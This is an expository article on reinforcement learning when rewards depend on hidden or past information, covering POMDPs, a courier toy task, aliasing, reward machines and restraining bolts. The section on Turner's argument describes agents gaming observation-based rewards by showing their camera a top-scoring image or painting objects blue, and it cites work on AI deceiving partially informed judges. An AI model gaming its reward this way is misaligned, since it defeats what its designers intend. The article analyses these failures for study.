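# Rewarding what a reinforcement learning agent cannot see: non-Markovian outcomes and corrections to the reward

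## Who sees what: states, observations, rewards and outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and what happened is scored with a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. An episode is one attempt from start to finish.

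Most of the basic theory assumes that the agent can see whatever its reward depends on, but in many ordinary tasks it cannot. For example, a robot may earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it, and by the time the robot arrives with the cup, nothing in the room shows that anyone did. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that such tasks are the norm in practice.

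### The basic model

In the simplest setting, the agent sees the full state, meaning everything about the environment that matters for what follows. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next state, so knowing earlier states would not improve the prediction. A reward with this property is called Markovian.

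A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks actions. What the policy should maximise is the expected return, where the return is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points that arrive three steps from now count for 7.29. The value of a policy at a state is the return it can expect from there on, and it obeys a simple recursion:

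$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\, V_\pi(s').$$

The value of taking an action in a state is that step's reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so an agent that sees the state does not need memory to act optimally.

Often the agent cannot see the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, it receives an observation $o$ at each step, with a probability $O(s',a,o)$ that depends on the action $a$ it took and the state $s'$ it reached. Its history is everything it has seen and done so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. A memoryless policy chooses from $o_t$ alone. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike, so a memoryless policy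 has to do the same thing in all of them. McCallum points out that if two states look the same but call for different actions, an agent that uses only its current percept will get at least one of them wrong. An agent with some memory will too if it has remembered too little or the wrong things.

The ideal thing to keep is a belief state, a probability $b(s)$ for each state given the history. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

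$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

For example, a robot might move along a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. It is equally likely to start in any of those three, and it tries to move east. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a blocked move leaves it where it is. If it does not see the goal after one move, its belief over the first, second and fourth squares becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt to move east without seeing the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot's history makes it fairly confident that it is in the fourth square, even though every square it has seen looks the same. A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the current state, so the agent loses nothing by discarding the rest. However,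 updating the belief requires $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent usually does not have.

### Three parties

When outcomes are hidden, three parties can have different information, so the usual reinforcement learning diagram, which shows only the agent and the environment, is too coarse.

The policy can use only the information available to it when it acts. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, represents this information as an internal state $z_t$, which the agent updates from its last action and newest observation. In an MDP, one can treat the internal state, the observation and the state of the world as the same thing, and it is easy to keep doing so in problems where they differ.

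The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the policy during training. It can use complete logs of finished episodes, and in a simulator it can read the true state, even if the policy never has access to it.

The reward may be computed by a line of code, a sensor, a customer or a paid rater. Murphy depicts the agent as computing its own rewards by comparing its internal state $z_t$ with a goal. The more common convention puts the computation outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it at will. A reward that depends only on $z_t$ cannot respond to anything $z_t$ leaves out, so the cases of interest here all need a reward computed outside the agent.

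Information can be missing on any side. Early, Bewley and colleagues, in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built a navigation task in which the environment state holds only the agent's position. A treasure zone pays +1 per step if the agent has already passed through another zone to pick up a key, and 0 otherwise. The program that computes the reward keeps track of the key. The position does not show it. They write the return as

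$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, u_{t+1}), \qquad u_{t+1} = \delta(u_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $u$ (their own letter is $h$) is a hidden variable that accumulates over the episode. It can stand for a fact about the world that the evaluator notices and the state omits, like the key. It can also stand for something in the evaluator's head, such as a mood that earlier events have soured.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the reverse arrangement, where the policy sees the full state and a human judge sees only part of it. They distinguish this from earlier work in which the learning algorithm lacks information, such as which rater gave which judgment. A fix for one of these problems can be useless for another.

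An agent can also see the state without seeing its reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay on agents that never perceive their reward directly, gives the example of a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight. The robot sees every ball and bin but does not know which metal is heavier, so it cannot tell whether it is doing well until it runs an experiment.

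### What makes an outcome non-Markovian

A non-Markovian outcome is a result that affects the reward and whose odds depend on something besides the agent's current observation and action, such as an earlier event or a hidden fact. Chance alone does not make an outcome non-Markovian. If a robot tosses a fair coin and earns a point for heads, the robot can already work out the odds from its current observation, and no memory or extra sensor would improve its estimate.

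So whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the agent observes. In another task that Early and colleagues built, the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps of an episode and +1 per step afterwards. This reward is non-Markovian for an agent that sees only its position, but adding a clock to the observation makes it Markovian. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) has a visual example, in which the current image shows whether the agent is standing on an item but not which items it visited before.

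Two research traditions describe this situation differently. In a POMDP, the reward depends on the current state, which the agent cannot fully see. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove assume the agent sees the current state but let the reward depend on the whole sequence of states so far, $R(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$, so policies have to map histories to actions. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) uses the same construction and keeps the expected discounted sum of rewards as the objective. Some simple goals need this kind of reward. For example, rewarding an agent only the first time it reaches a place requires knowing that it has not been there before.

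The two descriptions differ mostly in what they count as part of the state. If the state is widened to include a record of open coffee requests, the coffee reward again depends only on the current state. A reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the events a reward depends on, is one way to keep such a record. If the agent cannot see the record, its problem is a POMDP. Learning depends on whether the agent ever received the missing information and whether it could still get it.

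### Four ways to miss an outcome

In the coffee robot example, the reward depends on a past event that is no longer visible. Bacchus and colleagues reward a delivery only if someone requested coffee first, perhaps within the last $k$ steps. The agent could observe the request when it was made, so it only needs to remember it.

A present fact can also be hidden from the start. In the tiger problem that Kaelbling and colleagues use, an agent stands before two closed doors. Opening the door with the tiger behind it gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10, so opening a door at random averages −45. The agent can instead listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl, the expected reward for opening the other door is still −6.5. Two growls from the same side raise it to about +6.7, but the best long-run plan is to keep listening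 until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five. Memory matters here too, but only because listening gives the agent something to remember.

Sometimes the result appears after the episode ends. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by stepping in front of the bullets. Whether the sacrifice was worth it depends on what happens next, such as whether the client escapes, and by then the robot no longer exists. If the model represents the robot's end by a single blank observation that repeats forever, and the reward may depend only on what is observable in principle, then everything that happens after the sacrifice earns the same reward, and the robot has no reason to prefer the ending in which the client lives. Somebody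 else can still see whether the client lived, and a training process could use what they saw.

The remaining case is a result that nobody measures, though often somebody could. The same essay mentions a donor who gives to a malaria charity and may never learn what the money did, although the health of the people it helped is measurable. The extreme case is a toy problem in which two states have different rewards but produce identical observations. The agent should always take one action under one hypothesis about the world, and always take the other action under a rival hypothesis. No experiment can tell the hypotheses apart, so no amount of experience helps, even though the agent has unlimited time and nothing irreversible can happen.

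Real tasks mix these cases.

### A courier and its parcels

In a toy delivery task, a courier robot picks up a parcel and reads its label, which is "sturdy" or "fragile" with equal odds. It makes no decision at pick-up. At the customer's door it sees only the door, and it chooses between a fast and a careful handover. A fast handover is worth +10 for a sturdy parcel and −10 for a fragile one, which breaks. A careful handover takes longer and is worth +4 for either parcel. The customer finds any damage the next day and tells the depot, which computes the reward. Rewards are not discounted.

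| Policy at the door | Sturdy parcel | Fragile parcel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Always careful | +4 | +4 | 4 |
| Fast if sturdy, careful if fragile | +10 | +4 | 7 |

Suppose first that the robot has no memory of the label. Every door looks the same to it, so it cannot follow the policy in the bottom row. Acting at random does not help either. A robot that chooses the fast handover with probability $p$ averages $0 \cdot p + 4(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 4 at $p = 0$. Randomness can help in other problems, since Kaelbling and colleagues note that memoryless policies tend to get stuck in loops unless they are randomised.

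A robot that remembers the label can follow the bottom row and average 7. One remembered bit is worth 3 points per parcel.

If the parcels have no labels at all, the best average is again 4, but for a different reason. This robot never receives the information that the forgetful robot lost, so even a perfect memory would not help it. In all three versions, the depot knows by the next day which fragile parcels broke. That report comes too late to change how the robot handled those parcels, however well anyone uses it to train the robot afterwards.

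The courier example also shows that remedies can differ in what they change. Some change the objective, and so which policy is best. If the depot started giving a reward of 11 for every careful handover, a robot that remembers labels would do best by being careful with every box, and its average under the original scoring would drop from 7 to 4. Other remedies change what the policy can condition on. Memory does this, and so would a fragile sticker on the side of the box that faces the robot at the door. Others change only how fast and how reliably the robot learns. If the depot kept the original scoring but sent its damage reports sooner, the robot might need fewer deliveries to find its best policy, but that policy would still average 4 without the label and 7 with it.

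## What learning does when the outcome is hidden

Over many deliveries, a courier robot that sees no label learns to value a fast handover at 0, the average of the +10 and −10 rewards it receives. This average is the effective reward, which is the true reward averaged over everything the agent cannot tell apart, given what it knows. How well the effective reward can replace the true reward depends on whether the agent knows its whole history or only the latest observation.

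### Averaging over the full history

For an agent that remembers its whole history $h_t$, the effective reward of action $a_t$ is

$$\bar r(h_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}[\,r_t \mid h_t,a_t\,]=\sum_s \Pr(s_t=s\mid h_t,a_t)\,R(s,a_t).$$

Replacing $r$ by $\bar r$ leaves the expected return of every history-based policy unchanged. The proof starts from the joint probability of the hidden states and the history, when the policy picks action $a_k$ with probability $\pi(a_k\mid h_k)$:

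$$\underbrace{\Pr(s_0)\Pr(o_0\mid s_0)\prod_{k=1}^{t}T(s_{k-1},a_{k-1},s_k)\,O(s_k,a_{k-1},o_k)}_{\text{environment}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\prod_{k=0}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}_{\text{policy}}$$

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) splits the probability of a history into the same two kinds of factor, though without hidden states. The policy has no access to the hidden states, so its factor does not depend on them. The probability of the hidden states given the history is the product of the factors divided by the sum of that product over all possible hidden states. The policy factor is the same in every term of the sum, so it cancels. The hidden states therefore have the same probabilities under any two policies that could have produced the history, and $\bar r$ does not depend on the policy.

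The rest is averaging in two stages, first over the hidden states and then over histories:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid h_t,a_t]\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\bar r(h_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The replacement therefore leaves the value of every policy unchanged, so optimal policies stay optimal. It also works for a result that appears after the episode, if the last step carries the reward and the average is conditioned on the complete history. If the courier's parcels have no labels, the depot could stop collecting damage reports and give a reward of 0 for every fast handover without changing any policy's average return.

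The proof holds only if the policy has no other source of information. Suppose a human driver steers the robot during training and can feel whether a parcel rattles. The driver hands over fast only when the parcel is sturdy, so every fast handover in the logs earns +10. A robot that copies the fast handover but cannot feel the rattle will average 0.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* uses the same replacement and points out that it does not preserve regret, the shortfall against a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Suppose the two hypotheses in the essay's toy problem, which no experiment can tell apart, are equally likely, and the right action has a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. Every policy then averages 0.5 per step, while the reference agent gets 1. After the replacement, both actions have a reward of 0.5 under either hypothesis, so the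 regret drops to zero although the agent performs no better. The effective reward can also be much more complicated than the original, since it depends on a whole history, while the original may depend on one state.

### Averaging over what the agent sees now

A memoryless robot at the customer's door knows only that it is at a door. The relevant average is now

$$\bar r_\pi(o,a)=\sum_s \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s\mid o)\,R(s,a),$$

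and the subscript $\pi$ does not cancel, because the robot's earlier actions affect which states lie behind the observation.

Suppose the courier can decline a parcel at pick-up, where it can still see the label, and that a declined parcel earns nothing. If it accepts everything, half the parcels at the door are sturdy and a fast handover averages 0. If it declines 80% of the fragile ones, 50 sturdy and 10 fragile parcels reach the door out of every 100 offered. Five in six are then sturdy, and a fast handover averages about 6.7, which beats the careful handover's 4. The door and the scoring are the same in both cases, but fast becomes the better choice once more than 70% of the parcels at the door are sturdy.

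This makes the robot's two decisions depend on each other. The average reward per parcel offered is:

| At pick-up | Always fast at the door | Always careful at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 4 |
| Decline 80% of fragile parcels | 4 | 2.4 |
| Decline all fragile parcels | 5 | 2 |

A robot that accepts everything and is always careful earns 4. If it changes only its handover, its earnings drop to 0, and if it changes only what it accepts, they drop to 2.4 or 2. A learning algorithm that improves one decision at a time will stay at 4, although declining every fragile parcel and handing over fast would earn 5. A robot that remembers the label does not get stuck this way and earns 7.

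### Aliasing

Aliasing means that different states produce the same observation, as the two kinds of parcel do at the door. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed how much it can cost with an example that has two states, two actions and one observation. In the left state, action B moves the agent to the right state and pays $+R$, while action A leaves it where it is and pays $-R$. In the right state the actions swap roles, so A moves and pays $+R$ while B stays and pays $-R$. The agent always wants to move, but it cannot see where it is. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the returns are:

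| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always moves | 10 |
| Always A, or always B | −8 from the better starting state, −10 from the other |
| Tosses a fair coin at each step | 0 |
| Alternates A and B | 10 or 8, depending on the starting state |

A deterministic memoryless policy must always repeat the same action. At best it earns +1 once, then stays in the wrong state at −1 per step. Choosing by coin flip gets the agent out of that state half the time, so a memoryless policy that randomises beats every deterministic one, and raising $R$ makes the gap arbitrarily large. Randomising did not help the courier at the door in the earlier example, because the handover was its only decision and did not affect what it faced next. Here each action determines the next hidden state. Alternating between the actions does better still, but the agent has to remember which one it took last.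 One bit of memory therefore recovers most or all of the reward the agent would earn if it could see the state.

Aliasing also affects which policy counts as best. An MDP has a policy that is best from every state, but with aliasing there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every observation. Singh and colleagues built a case where making one action more likely at an ambiguous observation raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another. The best memoryless policy therefore depends on how much weight each starting point gets. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The same paper adds that memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice.

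Standard algorithms have a further problem. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ after observing $o$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It updates each estimate from the reward it just received and the best estimate at the next observation. In an MDP it finds the right values whatever policy gathers the data, provided that policy keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues proved that under aliasing, with a fixed exploring policy, it converges to

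$$Q(o,a)=\sum_s \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s\mid o,a)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}\Pr(o'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(o',a')\Big],$$

where $\Pr_\pi(s\mid o,a)$ is the long-run share of each hidden state under the exploring policy. The answer depends on how the agent explored.

Suppose the courier declines 80% of fragile parcels while it explores. Q-learning then estimates the value of a fast handover at about 6.7. It gives the same value to accepting a fragile parcel, because it uses the estimate from the door, where the courier no longer distinguishes fragile parcels from sturdy ones. Declining is worth 0, so the learned policy accepts every parcel and hands it over fast, for an actual average reward of 0. If training continues on this new behaviour, fragile parcels rise to half of those at the door, the estimate for a fast handover falls, and the courier ends up accepting every parcel and handing it over carefully,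 for an average reward of 4.

An algorithm that averages the returns of complete episodes avoids the error at pick-up, because it would record that a fragile parcel followed by a fast handover earned −10. Singh and colleagues point out that, when evaluating a fixed policy in tasks that end, averaging complete returns finds the right values where one-step updates do not. Averaging returns still cannot make the robot choose a different action for each parcel at the door.

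### Turner's argument about rewards on single observations

In the courier example, the depot knows what was in the box even if the robot does not. Turner (2019) argued in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* that if the reward function can score only the agent's current observation, there may be no reward function whose best policy is the behaviour the designer wants.

1. The agent is far-sighted and capable enough to find the best policy for whatever reward it gets.
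2. It sees only part of the world, so many different situations produce the same camera image.
3. The reward depends on the current image alone. Turner allows the designer an ideal scorer, a moral and intelligent person who can study each image at length.
4. Even this person cannot grade an image in isolation. A black image could mean anything, and a picture of people dying could be a perfect forgery.
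5. The designer therefore has to pick scores for which the best obtainable sequence of images happens to come from good behaviour. Whether any such scores exist depends on what the agent can do in its environment.

Turner claims only that the scores might not exist, and these premises do not prove that they never do. The conclusion does follow in one simple case, where the agent can hold any picture in front of its camera. Whatever the scores are, some image has the highest one, and an agent that always shows itself this image earns the maximum at every step. The desired behaviour can at best tie with this, and only if it also produces a top-scoring image at every step.

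Far-sightedness matters because setting up the picture takes time. If the setup takes ten steps without reward, an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ still collects 90% of the largest possible return, while one with $\gamma=0.5$ collects 0.1% and may do better by behaving as intended.

A newsletter summary in the comments gives a more everyday example. Suppose a designer wants a robot to gather the blue blocks in a room and rewards it for having blue in view. This could work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks, but could fail if it also has a brush and blue paint. Turner concludes that alignment, the match between what an agent does and what its designer wants, is a property of the reward function and the environment together.

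He adds that scoring the last $n$ observations together does not help unless $n$ is very large, though the problem probably eases when each observation is rich. The problem disappears when the agent sees the full state, at least in finite deterministic environments. It also does not apply to methods that grade whole sequences of observations, such as deep reinforcement learning from human preferences. He thought it quite possible that designers would end up using a method that avoids the problem.

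The newsletter's author agreed that basing rewards on observations is a bad idea, but saw the argument as a more general form of the one about wireheading, where an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. On this view, blocking wireheading is not enough if the agent can find another unintended way to score highly. Another commenter proposed scoring the agent's internal model of the world instead of its camera image, an approach discussed later under corrections for agents that influence outcomes. The sceptical reply was that someone would still have to identify the right thing in that model, such as what counts as a diamond, precisely enough that the definition still holds under heavy optimisation.

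A third commenter asked why an agent that sees the full state would not also show itself blue images. It might if the reward were badly chosen, but the designer could then choose a better reward that scores "looking at a blue card" and "looking at a blue block" differently, because they would be different states. The designer could not do this if the reward depended on images alone.

Turner has since withdrawn his endorsement of the essay. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying a goal, and compares reward to a learning rate for each piece of training data. This challenges premise 1, which connects the best policy to what training produces, but does not affect the claim about which policies maximise which rewards.

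Grading histories helps because the effective reward, which depends only on the history and action, ranks all history-based policies exactly as the true reward does. A designer who knew the probabilities of the hidden states could therefore always write a suitable reward on histories, even where no reward on single images would work.

### Tasks that fit no Markovian reward

Full observation removes Turner's problem if the designer wants one particular deterministic policy, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for that policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call expressing a single such policy rather trivial. Designers often want something less specific, and then full observation may not be enough.

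Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied three kinds of task in finite environments whose state the agent sees:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- a partial ordering of policies, which ranks some above others and may leave some pairs unranked;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

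For each kind they proved that some combination of environment and task fits no Markovian reward. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. Suppose for simplicity that the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Its return is then proportional to $x_i+y_j$, where $x_i$ is the reward for action $i$ in the first state and $y_j$ is the discounted reward for action $j$ in the second. Both acceptable policies, $x_1+y_2$ and $x_2+y_1$, must beat both unacceptable ones, $x_1+y_1$ and $x_2+y_2$. But

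$$(x_1+y_2)+(x_2+y_1)=(x_1+y_1)+(x_2+y_2),$$

so this is impossible. A Markovian reward scores each choice separately, and whether the choices differ is a fact about the pair. Abel and colleagues state that no other choice of transitions or discount factor would rescue the example. An instruction to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, fails for the same reason.

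A reward that depended on the previous action would solve both tasks, by giving 1 for a different action in the first and for a repeated one in the second. The policy would also need the previous action as an input. In these examples the agent sees the full state of the environment, but that state doesn't include the previous action, which both tasks depend on.

Some failures disappear under a looser standard, which requires only that every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one. If three of the four policies are acceptable and only "action 2 in both states" is not, no reward makes exactly those three optimal. But giving action 2 a smaller reward than action 1 in each state ranks all three above the fourth, though they no longer tie. The task of choosing different actions in the two states fails even the looser standard, as the same sum shows.

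Linear programming can efficiently check whether a suitable reward exists in a finite environment. A policy's value is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues ran this check on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, no reward fit some of the sets, and such failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

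They also found tasks that a reward can capture in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them. This supports Turner's point that a designer must know the environment, and it holds even when the agent sees everything.

Abel and Ho (2026) restate the main theorem too strongly in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. An environment with one state is a counterexample, since the designer can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action.

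### Which preferences a sum of rewards can express

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories and gambles between them. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, there is a utility $u(h)$ whose average ranks all gambles in the order of preference. A suitable reward then always exists, namely the change in utility that each step causes. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Computing them may require a complete record of the past.

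A Markovian reward exists only under a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their utility by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, whatever the futures are. The coffee robot's task breaks this rule. Without a request, delivering coffee and doing nothing have the same utility, so the difference is 0. If a request comes first, delivering coffee is worth 1 more than doing nothing. Multiplying 0 by any factor cannot give 1, so the reward must depend on a record of the request, such as the one a reward machine keeps.

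Training on hard problems rarely finds the best policy, so it also matters how a reward ranks the others. Skalse and Abate therefore ask when a Markovian reward can reproduce a full ranking of policies, and find that it usually cannot for three classes of task. In tasks with several objectives, it can do so only if the ranking amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. It cannot express a rule such as "do as well as possible on whichever objective is worst", because what to do next can depend on how much of each the agent has already collected. It also cannot express aversion to risk, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Finally, it typically cannot express requirements about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

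Memory cannot remove all these limits. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs any gain elsewhere. A single number per step cannot express this, even with a perfect record of the past. They instead give each step two numbers, one for safety and one for ordinary reward, and compare policies on ordinary reward only when they tie on safety.

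An agent can account for aversion to risk if it keeps track of how much reward it has collected. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents whose state includes this running total, called the "stock". Dynamic programming works out the best policy backwards from the final step. In tasks of fixed length without discounting, it can normally maximise only the expected return or the expectation of an exponential function of the return. Adding the stock lets it maximise any expected utility of the final total. For example, a robot that needs ten points by the end of the day should take a gamble when it has seven and refuse the same gamble when it has ten, which it can do only if its state includes its total.

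## Giving the agent a memory of what the reward depends on

Adding a running total is one case of a more general approach, extending the state until it contains whatever the reward depends on. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove developed this approach in 1996 for their non-Markovian reward decision processes, in which rewards depend on history.

Nobody can list a reward for every possible history, so Bacchus and colleagues described the histories they wanted to reward in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "previously" and "since". For the coffee robot, a formula might be "the robot is delivering coffee, and someone has asked for it since the last delivery". The agent can check this without searching its whole history if it keeps one bit, $c_t$, which is 1 if a request is open at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then $c_t=1$ if somebody asks at step $t$, or if $c_{t-1}=1$ and the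 robot did not deliver at step $t-1$. Adding this bit to the state makes the coffee reward Markovian again. If requests expire after $k$ steps, the state needs a countdown with $k+1$ values instead.

The extended environment is an ordinary MDP, so Q-learning and other standard algorithms work on it. Every policy for it corresponds to a history-based policy for the original task with the same expected return, and vice versa. The extension therefore changes only what the policy can condition on, not the objective.

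### Reward machines

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, which packages the extra state and the reward rule together. A simple reward machine has:

- a finite set $U$ of machine states, with a start state $u_0$;
- a set of events, and a labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ that determines which events occur when action $a$ takes the environment from $s$ to $s'$;
- a transition function $\delta_u(u,\ell)$, which gives the next machine state when the events $\ell$ occur in machine state $u$;
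- a reward function $\delta_r(u,\ell)$, which gives the reward for that step.

The agent then learns in the product of the environment and the machine, whose states are pairs $(s,u)$. The environment part moves as before, the machine part follows the events, and the reward is Markovian:

$$\Pr\big((s',u')\mid(s,u),a\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if } u'=\delta_u(u,L(s,a,s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

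The courier robot from the earlier example needs a machine with two states. State 0 is the start state, and state 1 means the robot has read a "fragile" label.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reads "fragile" | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | fast handover | 0 | +10 |
| 0 | careful handover | 0 | +4 |
| 1 | fast handover | 0 | −10 |
| 1 | careful handover | 0 | +4 |

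All other events leave the machine state unchanged and give no reward. The robot still sees the same door, but its input is now either (door, 0) or (door, 1), so it can learn a different action for each. It hands over quickly in the first case and carefully in the second, for an average reward of 7 instead of 4.

This machine gives the reward at the door, a day before the depot learns of any damage. It can do this because the label determines whether a fast handover breaks the parcel. The depot could also keep its own scoring and give the robot only the machine state. The gain from 4 to 7 would be the same, because it comes from the extra bit of input.

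### Reusing each experience for every machine state

Ordinary Q-learning on the product updates one estimate per step, the one for the machine state the agent was actually in. Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm, QRM, updates all of them. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe the procedure. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with events $\ell$, the algorithm goes through every machine state $u$, looks up the reward and the next machine state $u'=\delta_u(u,\ell)$ that would have followed, and updates

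$$Q_u(s,a)\leftarrow Q_u(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\delta_r(u,\ell)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{u'}(s',a')-Q_u(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Suppose the courier hands over a fragile parcel fast. The machine is in state 1, so the algorithm moves the estimate for a fast handover in state 1 towards −10. The same event in state 0 would have given a reward of +10, so the algorithm also moves the estimate for state 0 towards +10, even though the parcel was fragile. One fast and one careful handover are enough to update all four estimates at the door, whereas ordinary Q-learning needs at least four deliveries.

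The trick requires access to the machine, because the algorithm must compute the reward the agent would have received in each machine state. The environment must also respond the same way in every machine state. If a broken parcel left glass on the doorstep that the robot then had to sweep up, QRM would wrongly include the sweeping in its estimate for sturdy parcels. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the action. It then proves that a version of QRM converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning: bounded rewards, infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed.

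Krug and Neider also tested how much the machine helps. In one task, a robot on a grid of 15 by 11 squares had to visit one office, then another, then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Q-learning without a machine did badly, since the robot's position does not show which offices it has visited. In a continuous version of the office, a neural network that received the last 100 states also did badly, although Krug and Neider thought that this window should have covered all the required steps. QRM and their own variant reached the maximum reward on the grid. The comparison favours the machines, because they come with a description of the task that the other methods lack. It still suggests that a short summary of the right events works better than a large window of raw history.

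### Restraining bolts

Unlike the courier robot, which could read the label for itself, the agent in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) never sees the features on which part of its reward depends. The name comes from Star Wars, where owners attach a restraining bolt to a droid to limit its behaviour. Here, an authority watches its own set of features and gives the agent an extra reward $r_i$ whenever the sequence of those features satisfies a temporal-logic formula $\varphi_i$. Each formula compiles into a deterministic finite automaton, which tracks how far the formula is from being satisfied. The agent receives the automaton's current state but not the features. A shorter account, *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), points out that one extra input variable, such as an integer, is enough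 to accommodate any bolt.

One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where the items and people are, but it cannot recognise anyone or remember who has had what. Without the bolt, it learns to bring one item to any person by the shortest path. The bolt's features are each guest's identity, age and items received, and it rewards the robot for serving exactly one drink and one snack to every guest and no alcohol to minors. With two guests, and so four deliveries, the robot took about a minute of simulation to learn a policy that satisfied the rules.

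The theorem behind this covers an agent with features $S$, an authority with features $\mathcal{L}$, and automata with state sets $Q_1,\dots,Q_m$. It assumes that the current values of $S$ and $\mathcal{L}$, together with the action, determine the probabilities of their next values, and that something outside the agent updates the automata. It states that the agent can then learn an optimal policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on an MDP with states $Q_1\times\dots\times Q_m\times S$. The agent needs no model of how its features relate to the authority's.

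The proof by De Giacomo and colleagues also needs a condition they do not state, that the current hidden features don't help predict the next ones once the agent's features and the automaton states are known. They argue that the current hidden features can drop out of the equation because the next automaton state follows from the current one and the next hidden features. But the current hidden features could still matter by helping to predict the next ones.

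The courier shows what can go wrong. Suppose the robot's own reward is +10 for a fast handover and +4 for a careful one, and a bolt adds −20 if the parcel breaks. The smallest automaton for "something has broken" has two states, and at the door it is in the same state whether or not the parcel is fragile, so a policy that uses only the door and the automaton state averages at most 4. A policy that also remembered the label from pick-up could average 7. An automaton with a separate state for "carrying a fragile parcel" would fix this, but a formula that mentions only breakage does not produce that state. The party robot would have a similar problem if the minors sat in different places every evening, since the automaton might register a minor only after the robot had served the wrong drink.

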